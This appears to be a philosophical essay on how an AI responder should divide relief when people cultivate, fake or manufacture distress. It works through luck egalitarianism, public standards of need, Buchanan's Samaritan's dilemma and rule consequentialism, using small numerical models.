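Most cultivated distress is due partly to choice and partly to luck. Someone may take up serious listening because they grew up in a musical family, with only a vague idea of how it will affect their working day. Cohen accepts that deciding what counts as a real choice may draw political philosophy into the problem of free will, and calls this "just tough luck". But he thinks we can treat choice as a matter of degree. The more relevant information a person had when they chose, the less cause they have to complain about the result. Nothing about anyone's situation is entirely due to their choices.

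Knight would place judgments of value on the same scale. Some people would feel great anguish at acting against their love of the theatre, while others would hardly notice. If such a judgment reduces responsibility at all, it should reduce it more for the first group. Knight would also ask how someone came to have the judgment, whether they knew the downsides of acting on it, and how other people with similar convictions and information behave. Other people's behaviour is the easiest of these to observe. If nearly everyone who learns the violin to a high standard becomes sensitive to noise, a violinist can't easily avoid the sensitivity without giving up the violin.

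We can add partial responsibility to our two-person model. A's distress has risen from 10 to 14, and B's is still 10. Suppose the responder ignores a fraction s of A's 4 cultivated units. It then gives A 7 − 2s units of relief, and total suffering is 49 + 4s².

| Share of the cultivated distress ignored | Relief to A | A suffers | B suffers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 49 |
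| Half | 6 | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| All | 5 | 40.5 | 12.5 | 53 |

Holding A fully responsible removes both extra units of relief A would have gained and adds 4 to total suffering. Holding A half responsible removes one of the two and adds only 1. A responder that mainly wants to reduce suffering can therefore make some allowance for choice while adding little suffering, but the added suffering rises quickly as the responder becomes stricter.

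The halfway share also makes sense when the responder is unsure how much of the increase A chose. Suppose it thinks A is equally likely to have chosen all of it or none of it. The right share is 5 units in the first case and 7 in the second. If giving too much is as bad as giving too little, and an error twice as large is more than twice as bad, the best share is the average, 6 units.

Rawls doesn't treat degrees of responsibility consistently. He opposes rewarding people for effort, partly because their willingness to make an effort depends on their abilities and circumstances, and there is no practical way to separate what they deserve credit for from good fortune. But the same is true of tastes. Cohen asks why partial responsibility for effort should earn no reward when partial responsibility for an expensive taste brings the full penalty. He doesn't think the difficulty of measuring responsibility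 justifies treating it as zero.

Measurement is still a serious problem in applying these principles. Dworkin deliberately set aside objections about whether we can tell how much of a difference in welfare comes from a particular source. An AI that divides up relief would have to make that judgment for each person, which might require knowing about their childhood, their motives and what they understood years ago. Cohen jokes about an official from the Ministry of Equality who calls to ask whether you are unusually happy today, and an investigation into how you became unhappy would be more intrusive still. Claimants would also learn to describe their tastes as unchosen.

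### Agony that someone chose to risk

A climber who knows the dangers goes up a cliff without a rope, falls, and is left in agony. If chosen risks cancel claims, the climber has no claim to a painkiller, and someone with an ordinary headache should get it first. Critics of luck egalitarianism think this result shows that the view is far too harsh, an argument known as the harshness objection.

In the model, let the climber's distress be 50 and the distress of another person, who has a headache, be 10, with 10 units of relief to divide. A responder that ignores the climber's distress gives all 10 units to the other person, which ends the headache and leaves the climber suffering 1,250. If all the relief went to the climber instead, the climber would suffer 800 and the other person 50, which is 400 less in total. It is hard to believe that the climber should suffer so much more because they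 chose to go climbing.

One reply from luck egalitarians is that justice isn't the only reason to help. Cohen compares two people with the same expensive interest, one of whom chose it knowing what it would cost while the other happened to acquire it. We might say of the first that "we must, in all charity, help him", but could less easily say that justice requires it. Cohen also says that equality can give way to other values when they conflict. This is reasonable for a person or government with many values, but it doesn't help a responder whose only objective is to minimize suffering, discounted by responsibility. Once that responder has discounted the climber's agony, it has no separate charitable reason to relieve it. A designer would need to add one, for instance by requiring the responder to relieve severe pain first, whatever its cause.

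Treating responsibility as a matter of degree also softens the view, most of all when the suffering is severe. Suppose the climber is 60 percent responsible, so the responder counts only 20 of the 50 units of distress. That is still twice the other person's distress, and the climber still gets all 10 units of relief. The climber's share doesn't fall to half until responsibility reaches 80 percent. Full responsibility would still leave the climber with no relief, but if Cohen is right that nothing in our lives is wholly due to choice, nobody is ever fully responsible. This is probably the best reply to the harshness objection, because it uses the luck egalitarian's own principle and needs no exception for emergencies.

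Another reply separates the decision to take a risk from what happens afterwards. If two climbers take the same route with the same care and only one falls, the difference between them is luck. If one climber in a thousand needs £50,000 of medical care, each climber could pay £50, and anyone who fell would have a full claim on the money. That changes the usual rule, since Cohen follows Dworkin in calling bad luck "brute" only when it doesn't result from a risk the person could have avoided. But it keeps the idea that people should pay for their choices, without leaving anyone in agony.

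Sharing the burden among risk-takers gives much less relief to people who cultivated their distress. Louis and the music lover set out to acquire an expensive taste and succeeded, rather than taking a small chance of one, so their share is close to the whole burden. That seems acceptable when they face only a disappointing dinner or a noisy afternoon, and the harshness objection has little force in those cases.

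### When somebody else chose

Someone raised on plovers' eggs may need them as an adult as badly as Louis does. Cohen mentions a person who prefers them because they were ordinary food in their childhood home, and contrasts this with a preference held out of conviction. The person raised on the eggs didn't choose their upbringing, so a luck egalitarian should give them the help that Louis can't have.

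This view can be exploited. If distress that people cultivate in themselves brings no extra relief, but distress that they cultivate in others does, claimants have a reason to cultivate distress in children, animals or AIs. Topan's AI that suffers at the sight of violet didn't choose to be that way, so its claim is as strong as that of someone born with an illness. Taking a hostage is an extreme case of using another's distress in this way.

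Punishing the sufferer for what somebody else did would be wrong, but refusing to discount its suffering doesn't settle who should pay to relieve it. Cohen thinks the basic egalitarian aim is to remove the effects of both exploitation and brute luck. The suffering AI has bad brute luck, and its makers are exploiting everyone who has to adapt to its needs. The obvious solution is to relieve the AI's suffering and charge its makers, in line with Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that people post a bond before creating a child. If the makers are anonymous, bankrupt or out of reach, the burden has to fall on the sufferer or on other innocent people. In that case, the responder can work out whom to blame by asking who made the choice, but still won't know what to do.

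The line between self and other isn't always clear, either. A fifty-year-old may suffer from a habit they took up at fifteen, when they knew very little about what it would do to them. Someone who shares Vinding's doubts about personal identity could say that the teenager imposed the suffering on another person. Luck egalitarians can reach a similar result without that claim, by holding the adult less responsible because the teenager knew so little.

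### Excluding suffering by what it is about

Rawls would exclude some preferences because of their content, however people came to have them. He thinks a preference to deny or limit other people's basic liberties shouldn't count when we decide what those liberties are, no matter how many people share it or how strongly they feel. In his words, such preferences "never, so to speak, enter into the social calculus". Cohen calls this the problem of offensive tastes. He thinks it defeats the welfarism that Sen criticized, but he would keep most of equality of welfare by equalizing only inoffensive welfare.

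The computer scientist Stuart Russell has similarly proposed that AI give no weight to sadism and envy. Suppose A's distress is 14, but 4 units of it come from resentment that B is comfortable. An AI following Russell's proposal would count only the other 10 and divide the relief evenly. This is the same division as when the 4 units came from a trained ear and the responder held A fully responsible, but the reason is different and doesn't require anyone to investigate A's past.

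Excluding distress for its content can give the opposite result from excluding it for its origin. Someone raised among bigots may be tormented by a neighbour's equal rights without having chosen to feel that way. A rule that discounts only chosen distress would count the torment in full, while Rawls would give it no weight in deciding what rights the neighbour should have. The music lover's distress is the reverse, since they chose to acquire it but wish nobody any harm. Rawls is surely right about the bigot, because a hateful upbringing doesn't justify taking away a neighbour's rights, even if it may be a reason to feel sorry for the person who had it.

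A responder can exclude the bigot's preference and still give weight to the pain. In a discussion of expensive musical tastes, Cohen suggests that someone who acquired one innocently should be able to get free therapy to remove it, if they want it and it is cheap to provide. A responder could offer the bigot something similar. This would treat the torment as suffering worth relieving while ruling out one way of relieving it, which is a weaker and more defensible position than giving the torment no weight.

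Envy is harder to exclude than sadism. A worker may be upset because a colleague earns twice as much for doing the same job, and this can look just like resentment of someone else's good fortune. If an AI ignores all distress about what other people have, it will miss some evidence of unfair treatment. To tell envy from a fair complaint, it would need a view about what each worker ought to earn, which it can't work out from how distressed they are.

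Some manufactured suffering would fail a test based on the content of a preference rather than on whether it was chosen. The interest group's AIs that suffer when exposed to certain political views could get relief only if other people lost their freedom to express those views, so Rawls would exclude their preference even though they never chose it. The AI that suffers at the sight of violet passes both tests, because it didn't choose its aversion and disliking a colour isn't hateful.

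## The view that need should be measured by a public standard

A responder that asks whether someone chose their distress, or whether it comes from hatred, still starts from how distressed they are. Some philosophers would instead start from conditions that other people can recognize as urgent, such as hunger or illness, and give little or no weight to how strongly the person feels.

### The monument and the meal

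Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and Urgency*, called a standard for comparing people's situations subjective if it relies only on their own preferences, and objective otherwise. His central example, which Cohen quotes, is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denies that this preference gives strangers as much reason to help the man build the monument as to help him eat, even if the burden on them would be the same. He allows that the man may have some claim to help with the monument, but thinks it is weaker than a claim to enough food.

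Most people will agree about the monument, but it is harder to say why they should. Scanlon wrote that the reasons for using objective standards seem "inconclusive and possibly circular". According to Rawls, Scanlon offered two ways of understanding urgency. On one of them, the standard is something people construct for moral argument, and it is useful because people with different preferences can all accept it. If that is right, it seems reasonable for people deciding whether to adopt a standard to consider how easily claimants could exploit it.

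In *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon (1996) says that Rawls's primary goods, and Sen's measure of what people are able to do and be, cover only the parts of a life that social institutions have a responsibility to provide for. Two people can score the same on either measure while one is much happier, so Scanlon calls them "very incomplete measures" of how well a life is going for the person living it. A friend has reason to care about the rest of that life too. Rawls similarly contrasts choosing a birthday present, which we do from intimate knowledge of the person, with the work of a doctor, who goes by medical need. An AI that allocates rooms to a whole office is in a position more like the doctor's.

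### Equal shares and hypothetical insurance

Under Rawls's principles, people can make claims only for primary goods. Wanting something intensely gives them no further claim, just as holding a belief firmly doesn't make it true. If an office followed the same idea, everyone might get equal time in the quiet room, and the music lover's share would stay the same even if the hum became more painful.

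Dworkin's equality of resources lets people's wants affect what they get, but people who want more of one thing must give up something else. As Pomona College's course notes explain, he imagines people on a desert island where nobody owns anything. They divide everything by auction, with equal means to bid. The division passes his "envy test" if nobody would swap their bundle for anyone else's. A tiny flat in Manhattan and a large ranch in Wyoming can be equal shares, because the value of each depends on what other people would bid for it. In the office, each employee could get the same number of tokens to spend on the quiet room, the good chair and the window desk. The music lover could still have the room more often, but would have to give up the chair.

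The auction does nothing for someone born blind, who will envy other people's bundles even if they were sold fairly. Nobody can buy insurance against a condition they already have, so Dworkin asks what insurance people would have bought if they hadn't known whether they had it. The government takes the average policy, charges everyone the premium through taxes, and pays the benefit to everyone with the condition. The payment depends on having the condition and on what people in general would have paid to insure against it, so a miserable blind person gets the same amount as a cheerful one.

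Suppose two people each have distress 10, with 10 units of relief to divide between them. One of them will develop a condition that raises distress to 14, and each is equally likely to be the one. If they care only about their own suffering, the best insurance policy gives 7 units to whoever develops the condition and 3 to the other. Each person then suffers 24.5 whoever develops it, compared with an average of 26.5 if they split the relief evenly. A responder minimizing total suffering would also choose 7 and 3. But the insurance bases relief on the condition's usual effect, so someone who develops it and claims a distress of 20 still gets 7.

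Real people also care about things other than suffering, and might prefer a holiday to more insurance. The Pomona College notes raise the objection that the average policy might then pay too little for a disabled person's needs. They also mention the complaint that nobody chose this insurance, so it is unclear how it could turn bad luck into the result of a choice.

The scheme also depends on what the imagined buyers know. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* ask why they can insure against blindness but not against expensive tastes. In Dworkin's version, the buyers know their ambitions, so they have little uncertainty about their tastes to insure against. However, when Cohen asked about people who are gloomy by temperament, Dworkin suggested asking whether someone would have insured against turning out gloomy. Cohen replied that if this matters, it should also matter that people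 might have insured against having tastes that happen to be expensive. If the buyers didn't know how sensitive they were, they would probably insure against being easily distressed. The payment would then depend on distress again, so people would again be rewarded for having more of it or pretending to.

### What happens to A and B

Suppose A and B have the same bad back, and the responder assigns a distress of 10 to anyone with that condition. The responder then gives each of them 5 of the 10 units, whatever they feel or say. The table compares this with the earlier responder, which relied on how distressed A appeared.

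| Case | A suffers, by apparent distress | Total, by apparent distress | A suffers, by public standard | Total, by public standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have 10 and report 10 | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| A's distress really rises to 14 | 24.5 | 49 | 40.5 | 53 |
| A has 10 but reports 14 | 4.5 | 29 | 12.5 | 25 |

Under the public standard, A gains nothing by lying, and B suffers 12.5 in every case. Cultivating distress adds 28 to A's own suffering, compared with 12 under the earlier responder. The difference is larger in a big group. Among a hundred people, cultivation added only 0.2 to A's suffering under the earlier responder, but it still adds 28 under the standard.

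A luck egalitarian who held A fully responsible for the extra distress would divide the relief in the same way, but would first have to find out how A came to have it. The public standard needs no such investigation, but it gives A only 5 units even if A was born with the extra sensitivity, which leaves an innocent person suffering 40.5.

### Pain that a measure of resources misses

Cohen's man with painful arms shows how serious this can be. Cohen distinguishes between how difficult an action is and how costly it is. Cycling to Heathrow with a passenger on the back is difficult, but it costs little if you have a free day and enjoy the challenge. Writing a cheque for £500 is easy but costly. Moving his arms is costly for the man but not difficult, so a measure of what he is able to do gives him no claim to his medicine.

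A defender of resources could say that the man does lack an ability, because he cannot move his arms without pain. Cohen accepts this, but answers that anyone who helps the man for this reason is responding to his pain and merely calling it a lack of resources. He adds the more ordinary case of arthritis, which makes movement both difficult and painful. It would be strange to compensate someone for the stiffness and ignore the pain. Similarly, Cohen thinks we should help poor people in Britain with their winter electricity bills partly because being cold is unpleasant, not only because it stops them doing things. An equal fuel allowance would also leave people who are more sensitive to cold less comfortable than everyone else.

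In the model, suppose the man's arm pain is 20 and B has a recognized disability that causes distress of 10. A responder that counts only disabilities gives B all 10 units, which leaves B with no suffering and the man with 200. Giving the man all 10 units instead would leave each of them with 50, halving the total. The gap grows with the severity of the pain. In the earlier case of one person with distress 510 among a hundred, allocating by distress leaves total suffering at 5,000, while equal shares leave it at 128,750, nearly all of it borne by that person.

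*The Resources of Liberal Equality* (Clayton, 2000) argues that Dworkin can avoid Cohen's objection by applying the envy test to anything other people have that a person regards as beneficial, including a life without pain. The man would prefer other people's painless arms, so he has a claim. Clayton contrasts him with Michael, who used to want only to play football, as his friend David still does. Michael then happens to develop a taste for cricket, which is more expensive. His welfare falls, but he is glad of the change and thinks his life is now more successful than David's. It seems wrong to give Michael more money than David to compensate him for something he considers good luck.

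The music lover resembles Michael if they wouldn't want their old, untrained ear back. This version of the envy test would therefore support helping the man with painful arms but not the music lover, regardless of what either of them chose. It seems the most promising of the replies to Cohen. But a person's claim would depend on whether they would rather lose their sensitivity, and the music lover could simply say that they would. Where a treatment exists, a responder could check by offering it. Otherwise, the responder would have to judge what someone would prefer in circumstances that will never arise. Clayton (2002) notes in *Liberal Equality and Ethics* that Rawls valued primary goods partly because a society can apply them publicly, whereas the judgments behind the envy test and hypothetical insurance are difficult and might weaken people's confidence that they are getting justice.

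A simpler way to help the man is to put severe pain on the list. Scanlon's standard of urgency doesn't have to be a list of resources, and almost everyone can recognize agony as urgent. The responder would then need some evidence of pain besides the claimant's word, such as a diagnosis. The man would get his medicine if doctors understood his condition, but people with equally bad pain that nobody can yet explain would still get no help.

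### Tastes that a person might never have had

Scanlon also thought that expensive tastes give people only a weak claim because the interests behind them are peripheral. However much such an interest means to someone, they might never have had it. He agreed with Rawls that people have some control over their desires and can sometimes "manufacture" a strong preference over time, but he thought this matters only because it shows that the interest is one a person could have lacked. On his view, how the preference actually arose doesn't affect the claim. Someone who decides to take up an activity has the same claim to help with pursuing it as someone who becomes absorbed in it through a series of chance encounters, although the history might matter if they later wanted help to give it up.

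May (1995) builds on this idea in *Equality, Resources and Primary Goods*. May argues that a scale from central to peripheral concerns separates disabilities from expensive tastes better than a distinction between choice and luck does, and gives a rationale for using primary goods.

For a responder worried about exploitation, a public standard has a clear advantage over luck egalitarianism. Luck egalitarianism gives claimants a reason to cultivate expensive tastes in others, but they gain nothing by doing so if a taste counts as peripheral however it arose. The AI that suffers at the sight of violet would likewise have only a weak claim to have violet things removed. That would thwart its makers, but the AI would still suffer.

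Cohen does think it matters how someone came by an expensive interest. He also questions the inference that an interest is unimportant because people might not have it. Religion looks like a counterexample, because many people have no religion, yet we think it especially urgent not to interfere with the religion of those who do. Scanlon had anticipated this objection and replied that "religion or something like it" has a central place in everyone's life. Cohen asks in what way the other things are like religion. If the likeness is just that they matter enormously to the people who have them, then urgency depends on the strength of people's feelings after all. If it is something else, Cohen can't see what every normal life contains that is relevantly like religion.

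Cohen is right that an interest can be uncommon and still urgent. His objection also points to a practical difficulty, because how common an interest is depends on how generally we describe it. Few people need silence for a trained ear, but everybody needs relief from pain, and the music lover could truthfully claim either. Whoever writes the standard has to decide which description counts, or claimants will choose the one that sounds more urgent.

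### Producing the listed condition

Claimants can also change their circumstances to fit the standard. Cohen says there is no moral difference between irresponsibly acquiring an expensive taste and irresponsibly losing a valuable resource. People can therefore still exploit a responder that ignores tastes but replaces every lost resource. If people with little money get extra help, someone can give their savings to a relative to qualify. If people with a diagnosed back injury get the good chair, someone can lift heavy boxes carelessly.

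Whether this benefits someone depends on how much the condition hurts. Suppose the responder counts a diagnosed back injury as distress 14 and everything else as 10. If A gets injured and actually has distress 14, A receives 7 units and suffers 24.5, twice as much as before. But if A gets the diagnosis while still at distress 10, A suffers only 4.5, the same as the liar in the original model. A public standard is therefore easiest to exploit when people can meet its conditions without much of the suffering that usually goes with them.

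The people who set the figures may also rely on what claimants report. If they average the reports of a hundred people with the same condition, one person who says 14 instead of 10 raises the average by only 0.04. But if all hundred agree to say 14, the average rises to 14.

A public standard gives less protection against threats. The responder can ignore a claimant who threatens to be miserable, but if the claimant threatens to break someone's leg, that injury would be on any sensible list of urgent needs. Similarly, somebody who wants to use an AI's suffering for gain could stop building AIs that hate violet and build ones with whatever condition is listed as urgent.

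### What the AI would be minimizing

A developer could make the list the AI's objective, so that the AI tries to leave as few people as possible in the listed conditions, giving most weight to the worst conditions. This AI would not be minimizing suffering. It would give the cheerful Tiny Tim his wheelchair, but if pain weren't on the list, it would leave Cohen's man in agony. Learning how much he suffered would give it no reason to change the list.

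Alternatively, the AI could keep minimizing suffering as its objective and use the list because it can't observe suffering directly. When A reports a distress of 14, ignoring the report leads to 4 more units of total suffering than believing it if the report is true, and 4 fewer if it is false. Ignoring the report is therefore better when it is more likely than not to be false, leaving aside any effect on what people report in future. Such an AI can still be minimizing suffering, although it will sometimes leave a person in more pain than it would if it knew the truth.

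But such an AI would usually have a reason to depart from the list. If A's report is equally likely to be true or false, the average total is 38 when the AI divides the relief 6 to 4, and 39 when it either fully believes the report or ignores it. But once A knows that the AI gives reports half weight, A can get 7 units by reporting 18. The 6 to 4 split is better only if people don't adjust their reports in this way, so an AI that minimizes suffering may do better to keep to the list even when it has some reason to believe A.

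## The view that the policy should be judged, not the single response

If an AI keeps to its list even when it half believes A's report, it accepts a worse division now so that claimants don't learn that reporting distress gets them more. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly in research on aid to the poor.

### The active and the passive Samaritan

In *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, a 1975 essay that The Independent Review republished in 2025, the economist James Buchanan described a helper whose readiness to help leads the recipient to stop helping themselves. In his model, a Samaritan chooses whether to give and a recipient chooses whether to work. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* gives the following rankings for the active version, with the Samaritan's first.

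| Active version | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan gives | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan does not give | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan does better by giving, whatever the recipient does. The recipient can see this, so they work less and still get the gift. The Samaritan might announce that they will give only to someone who works. A recipient who believed this would work, because working would bring them 3 and not working would bring them 1. But once the recipient has stopped working, the Samaritan prefers giving (3) to refusing (1), so the recipient has no reason to believe the announcement.

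In the passive version, the Samaritan wants to help only if the recipient isn't working. Sescon describes two stable outcomes: the recipient works and gets nothing, or works less and gets help. The following rankings fit that description.

| Passive version | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan gives | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Samaritan does not give | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The outcome now depends on who moves first. If the Samaritan can rule out giving before the recipient decides, the recipient works, which is the best outcome for the Samaritan. If the recipient stops working first, the Samaritan gives, which is the best outcome for the recipient. Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, obtained the same result when the gift and the effort can be any size. People who earn less are needier and receive more, so a recipient who moves first can extract money by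 working less.

A suffering-minimizer is more like the passive Samaritan than the active one. It doesn't care whether anyone works, but it would rather they managed without its resources, which could relieve somebody else. The active Samaritan also minds being let down. In *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, Dughera and Marciano (2023) found that altruism alone doesn't explain Buchanan's versions of the dilemma. They had to add that the Samaritan dislikes helping someone who makes no effort in return.

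That displeasure was central for Buchanan. According to an essay on his work in ProMarket, he objected to the unequal relationship in which one side makes all the effort. He left out any satisfaction the Samaritan might take in giving, because a contented Samaritan would have no dilemma even though the inequality would remain. Marciano (2014) argues in *Exploitation, Mutual Advantage and The Myth of the Samaritan's Dilemma* that Samaritans gain from their altruism. The active table supports this, since both players prefer the outcome in which the Samaritan gives and the recipient stays idle to either outcome without a gift. A suffering-minimizer therefore has to judge its help by whether it leads to more suffering than it relieves, not by whether it is being taken advantage of.

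Buchanan's remedy was what he called strategic courage. The Samaritan refuses to help until the recipient makes an effort, and puts up with the pain of watching the recipient go hungry in the meantime. The Samaritan might do this because they expect the future benefits to outweigh the present pain, or because they follow an "ethic of personal responsibility" and help only people who try. Buchanan thought that people in rich modern societies had become too soft for either. FEE's *The Samaritan's Dilemma and the Welfare State* (1991) includes his example of a teacher who raises one student's grade after the student complains, which leads more students to complain.

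Dughera and Marciano also found that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show strategic courage. This makes sense because refusing someone hurts more the more one cares about them. A suffering-minimizer that takes one case at a time is in the worst position, because it has no dislike of idleness and no principle of responsibility to weigh against the suffering it sees.

### Plans that stop being best

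The Samaritan's announcement fails because of what economists call time inconsistency, where the best plan to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the moment comes. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build. If people believed that the government would refuse to pay for flood defences, they would stay away. But once houses are standing, defences are worth the cost. People foresee that the government will pay, so they build. The government makes the best choice it can at each point, yet the flood plain is built on and the government has to pay to protect it.

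*Altruism and Time Consistency* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 1988) applied this kind of reasoning to people who care about each other, and to cases such as a welfare office and its client. One side can free-ride on the other's concern by acting first and leaving the other to deal with the result. This can happen even when the recipient also cares about the giver.

*Efficiency-Enhancing Signalling in the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Lagerlöf, 2002) models how concern for someone discourages them from saving. A and B each have an income of 10. B decides how much to save for later, and A sees what B has saved before deciding how much to give. If B saves s and receives t, B's welfare is log(10 − s) + β log(s + t), where β measures how much B cares about the later period. A's welfare is log(10 − t) plus α times B's welfare, where α measures A's altruism. A's best gift is (10αβ − s)/(1 + αβ), as long as that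 isn't negative.

Let β be 0.8 and α be 1.25. A's gift is then (10 − s)/2, so each unit B saves reduces the gift by half a unit, like a 50 percent tax on saving. B saves nothing, gets 5 from A, and has 10 to spend now and 5 later. If B could count on the same 5 regardless, B would save about 1.67 and be better off. A would be better off too, because A would give no more and would be glad to see B better off. But B doesn't save 1.67, because doing so would cut A's gift to 4.17.

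More altruism doesn't always make this worse. In Lagerlöf's model the waste appears only when A's concern is neither too weak nor too strong. With these numbers, once α reaches 5, A gives B at least 8 of A's 10 units. B then expects so much that it would have no reason to save even if saving didn't reduce the gift. A responder with many claimants can't solve the problem by giving this much, because whatever it gives to one is unavailable to the others.

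The problem is also milder when the helper doesn't know how needy the recipient is. In another of Lagerlöf's examples, the recipient is either rich or poor and decides whether to save or squander. The helper gives nothing to savers, a small gift to squanderers who seem rich, and a large one to squanderers who seem poor. Both types would squander if the helper could tell them apart. When the helper can't, one stable outcome is that only the rich squander. The poor save because, if they squandered, the helper would take them for rich and give them only the small gift. The helper does better in this outcome, but the poor do worse than if the helper had known they were poor. If the recipient is at least as likely to be poor as rich, there is another stable outcome in which both types squander and get the large gift.

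One remedy is to take the choice away from the recipient. Lindbeck and Weibull suggest compulsory social security, which makes people provide for their own old age so that nobody has to rescue them. Other economists suggest that the government make its first transfer in a form people can't spend at once, such as an investment they can't quickly sell. Both measures work for savings but less well for distress, because nobody can force a person to store up comfort. The nearest equivalent is the pool in which every climber pays for the few who fall.

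### When answering every case makes things worse

Suppose a responder meets 10 cases of manufactured suffering a year even if it never answers one, because some people hope it will relent. If it answers a share q of the cases, the number rises to 10(1 + aq), where a measures how strongly people respond to the prospect of relief. If a is 2, answering every case triples the number to 30. Each case causes 10 units of suffering, or 4 if the responder answers it.

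Once a case exists, answering it always saves 6 units. If the responder takes the cases as given and considers them one at a time, it will answer them all. To judge the policy, it must also count the cases that its answers bring about. The average case contains 10 − 6q units of suffering, so the total is

10(1 + aq)(10 − 6q) = 100 + (100a − 60)q − 60aq².

Answering nobody leaves 100 units. Answering everybody leaves 40(1 + a), which is less than 100 only if a is below 1.5.

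| a | Answer none | Answer half | Answer all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 87.5 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 | 105 | 80 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 122.5 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 140 | 120 |

If a is 2, the same objective implies both that the responder should answer each of the 30 cases it meets and that it should have had a policy of answering none.

The middle column shows that half-measures can be worse than either extreme. Answering half the cases attracts half of the possible extra ones and leaves half of the larger total without help. The last term of the formula is negative whenever a is positive, so the graph of total suffering against q is concave, bending downwards like part of an arch. The lowest point of such a curve is always at one end, so the best policy is to answer everybody or nobody.

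This depends on cases rising in proportion to q. Suppose instead that producing suffering takes some effort, so the number of cases stays at 10 unless the chance of relief is above one in three, when it jumps to 30. The responder could then answer a third of the cases, perhaps by lottery. There would still be only 10 cases, and total suffering would be 80, which is lower than if it answered every case or none. A designer would therefore need to know how people respond across the whole range of policies, not just have a single estimate of a from the field.

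The example also leaves out people whose suffering nobody manufactured. In an opinion piece in the Concord Monitor, Paul Levy objected that Buchanan had rigged his game by casting the recipient as a parasite. Levy argued that it would go differently with a hungry child, or with someone who works two jobs and still can't afford health care. If we add M innocent cases that the responder can't tell from the manufactured ones, answering everybody is better than answering nobody as long as a is below 1.5 + 0.15M. With 90 innocent cases the limit is 15, so relief would have to attract more than 150 extra cases before a blanket refusal made sense. Levy is right that the proportions matter a great deal. Refusal is a plausible policy only where manufactured cases make up much of the total or the responder can pick them out fairly well.

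The kind of help matters too. Sescon argues that the Samaritan's dilemma arises only when help replaces the recipient's own effort. In one example, a farming household that can't grow enough food works four hours a day. If someone gives them just enough food to cover the shortfall, they keep working four hours, but if they get more, they may cut back to two. If they have spare land and someone provides a tractor and training, they may work eight. Without spare land, they might rent out the tractor and work less.

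Whether relief encourages distress depends on what is offered. Access to the quiet room rewards people for becoming sensitive to noise, whereas treatment that made the hum bearable would be useless to anyone who only wanted the room. By changing what it offers, a responder may be able to reduce demand enough to answer everybody.

### Making a refusal believable

Suppose a is 2 and the responder has announced that it will refuse. Ten people suffer anyway. By answering all ten, it could cut this year's total suffering from 100 units to 40. If claimants then expected relief every year, each later total would be 120 instead of 100. Giving in therefore prevents 60 units of suffering now but adds 20 in each later year, so refusing is better if there are more than three later years.

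A responder that evaluates each act separately can also work this out, because the effects of a response include its influence on later claimants. With enough foresight, it will often refuse as well. Judging the act and judging the policy give different results when a response has little influence on what people do later, for example because nobody will hear of it.

Foresight may not be enough, though. Suppose everybody knows the responder will be replaced after ten years. In the tenth year it has no future to protect, so it will answer. Claimants can work that out, so refusing in the ninth year won't deter anyone in the tenth, and the responder has no reason to refuse in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth year, and so on back to the first. Real claimants probably don't reason so far ahead. But Schmidtchen's *To Help or not to Help* also concludes that punishing recipients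 in repeated encounters doesn't solve the dilemma, and that handing the decision to an agent is the only solution that works among those it considers.

The agent follows instructions that somebody fixed in advance and has no power to change them. Jakob Svensson proposed in 2000 that aid donors delegate to an agent who is less concerned about poverty than they are. Hagen shows in *Samaritan Agents?* that this can be a mistake. Promising a larger share to recipients for whom aid is less productive sometimes improves efficiency, and donors who don't care very much about redistribution would then do better with an agent who cares about it more than they do. So a designer shouldn't assume that the AI least concerned about suffering makes the best delegate.

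An organization can also bind itself with its own rules. Emily Skarbek's *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* shows how private groups can adopt such rules, using the example of an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s. According to Dughera and Marciano's *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma* (2025), Buchanan recommended an ethic of responsibility and institutions that keep helpers from becoming personally involved. Keeping helpers at a distance makes it easier for them to refuse, but also harder for them to notice when a refusal is a mistake.

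Fixing the response in advance has another limit. Dijkstra proves that an altruist who moves first can get the outcome they most want only if the other person's choices affect nobody else, on balance. A recipient whose idleness hurts only themselves has every reason to choose sensibly once the gift is settled. But making an AI that suffers harms a third party. A fixed refusal removes one motive for making such an AI, but the maker may still have others.

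### Refusing someone who is already in pain

Suppose the responder has adopted the best policy and now faces someone in agony whom it must refuse under that policy. Helping this one person would reduce suffering, even if they caused their own agony in the hope of relief.

Rule consequentialists hold that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. If a is 2, they can say that the refusal is right. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected to this kind of view in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956). He called it "rule worship" to keep a rule because it usually does good when we are sure that breaking it this time would do more good. A responder that wants less suffering seems to lose sight of the rule's purpose if it leaves someone in agony to follow the rule.

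One answer is that an exception always has a downside if people can foresee it. Suppose the responder refuses in public but gives in whenever nobody will find out. Claimants who guess this will come to it in private, and the responder will end up with its 30 cases after all. The same point helps answer an old argument that rule consequentialism collapses into judging acts one by one. According to that argument, the best rule would always include an exception for every case in which breaking it does more good. But people plan around a rule's exceptions too, so the rule with all those exceptions can lead to more suffering than the strict one.

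But this answer covers only exceptions that claimants could have anticipated. If someone produces agony without having heard of the responder, or through a misunderstanding that won't recur, relieving it doesn't weaken deterrence. Rule consequentialists need another reason to refuse in such a case. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), the philosopher Brad Hooker defends rule consequentialism by arguing that it fits our considered moral convictions better than its rivals do. His argument doesn't assume that our overriding aim is to produce the best consequences. An agent whose only objective is to minimize suffering can't use this defence. It would be engaging in rule worship if it kept the rule when an exception would reduce total suffering.

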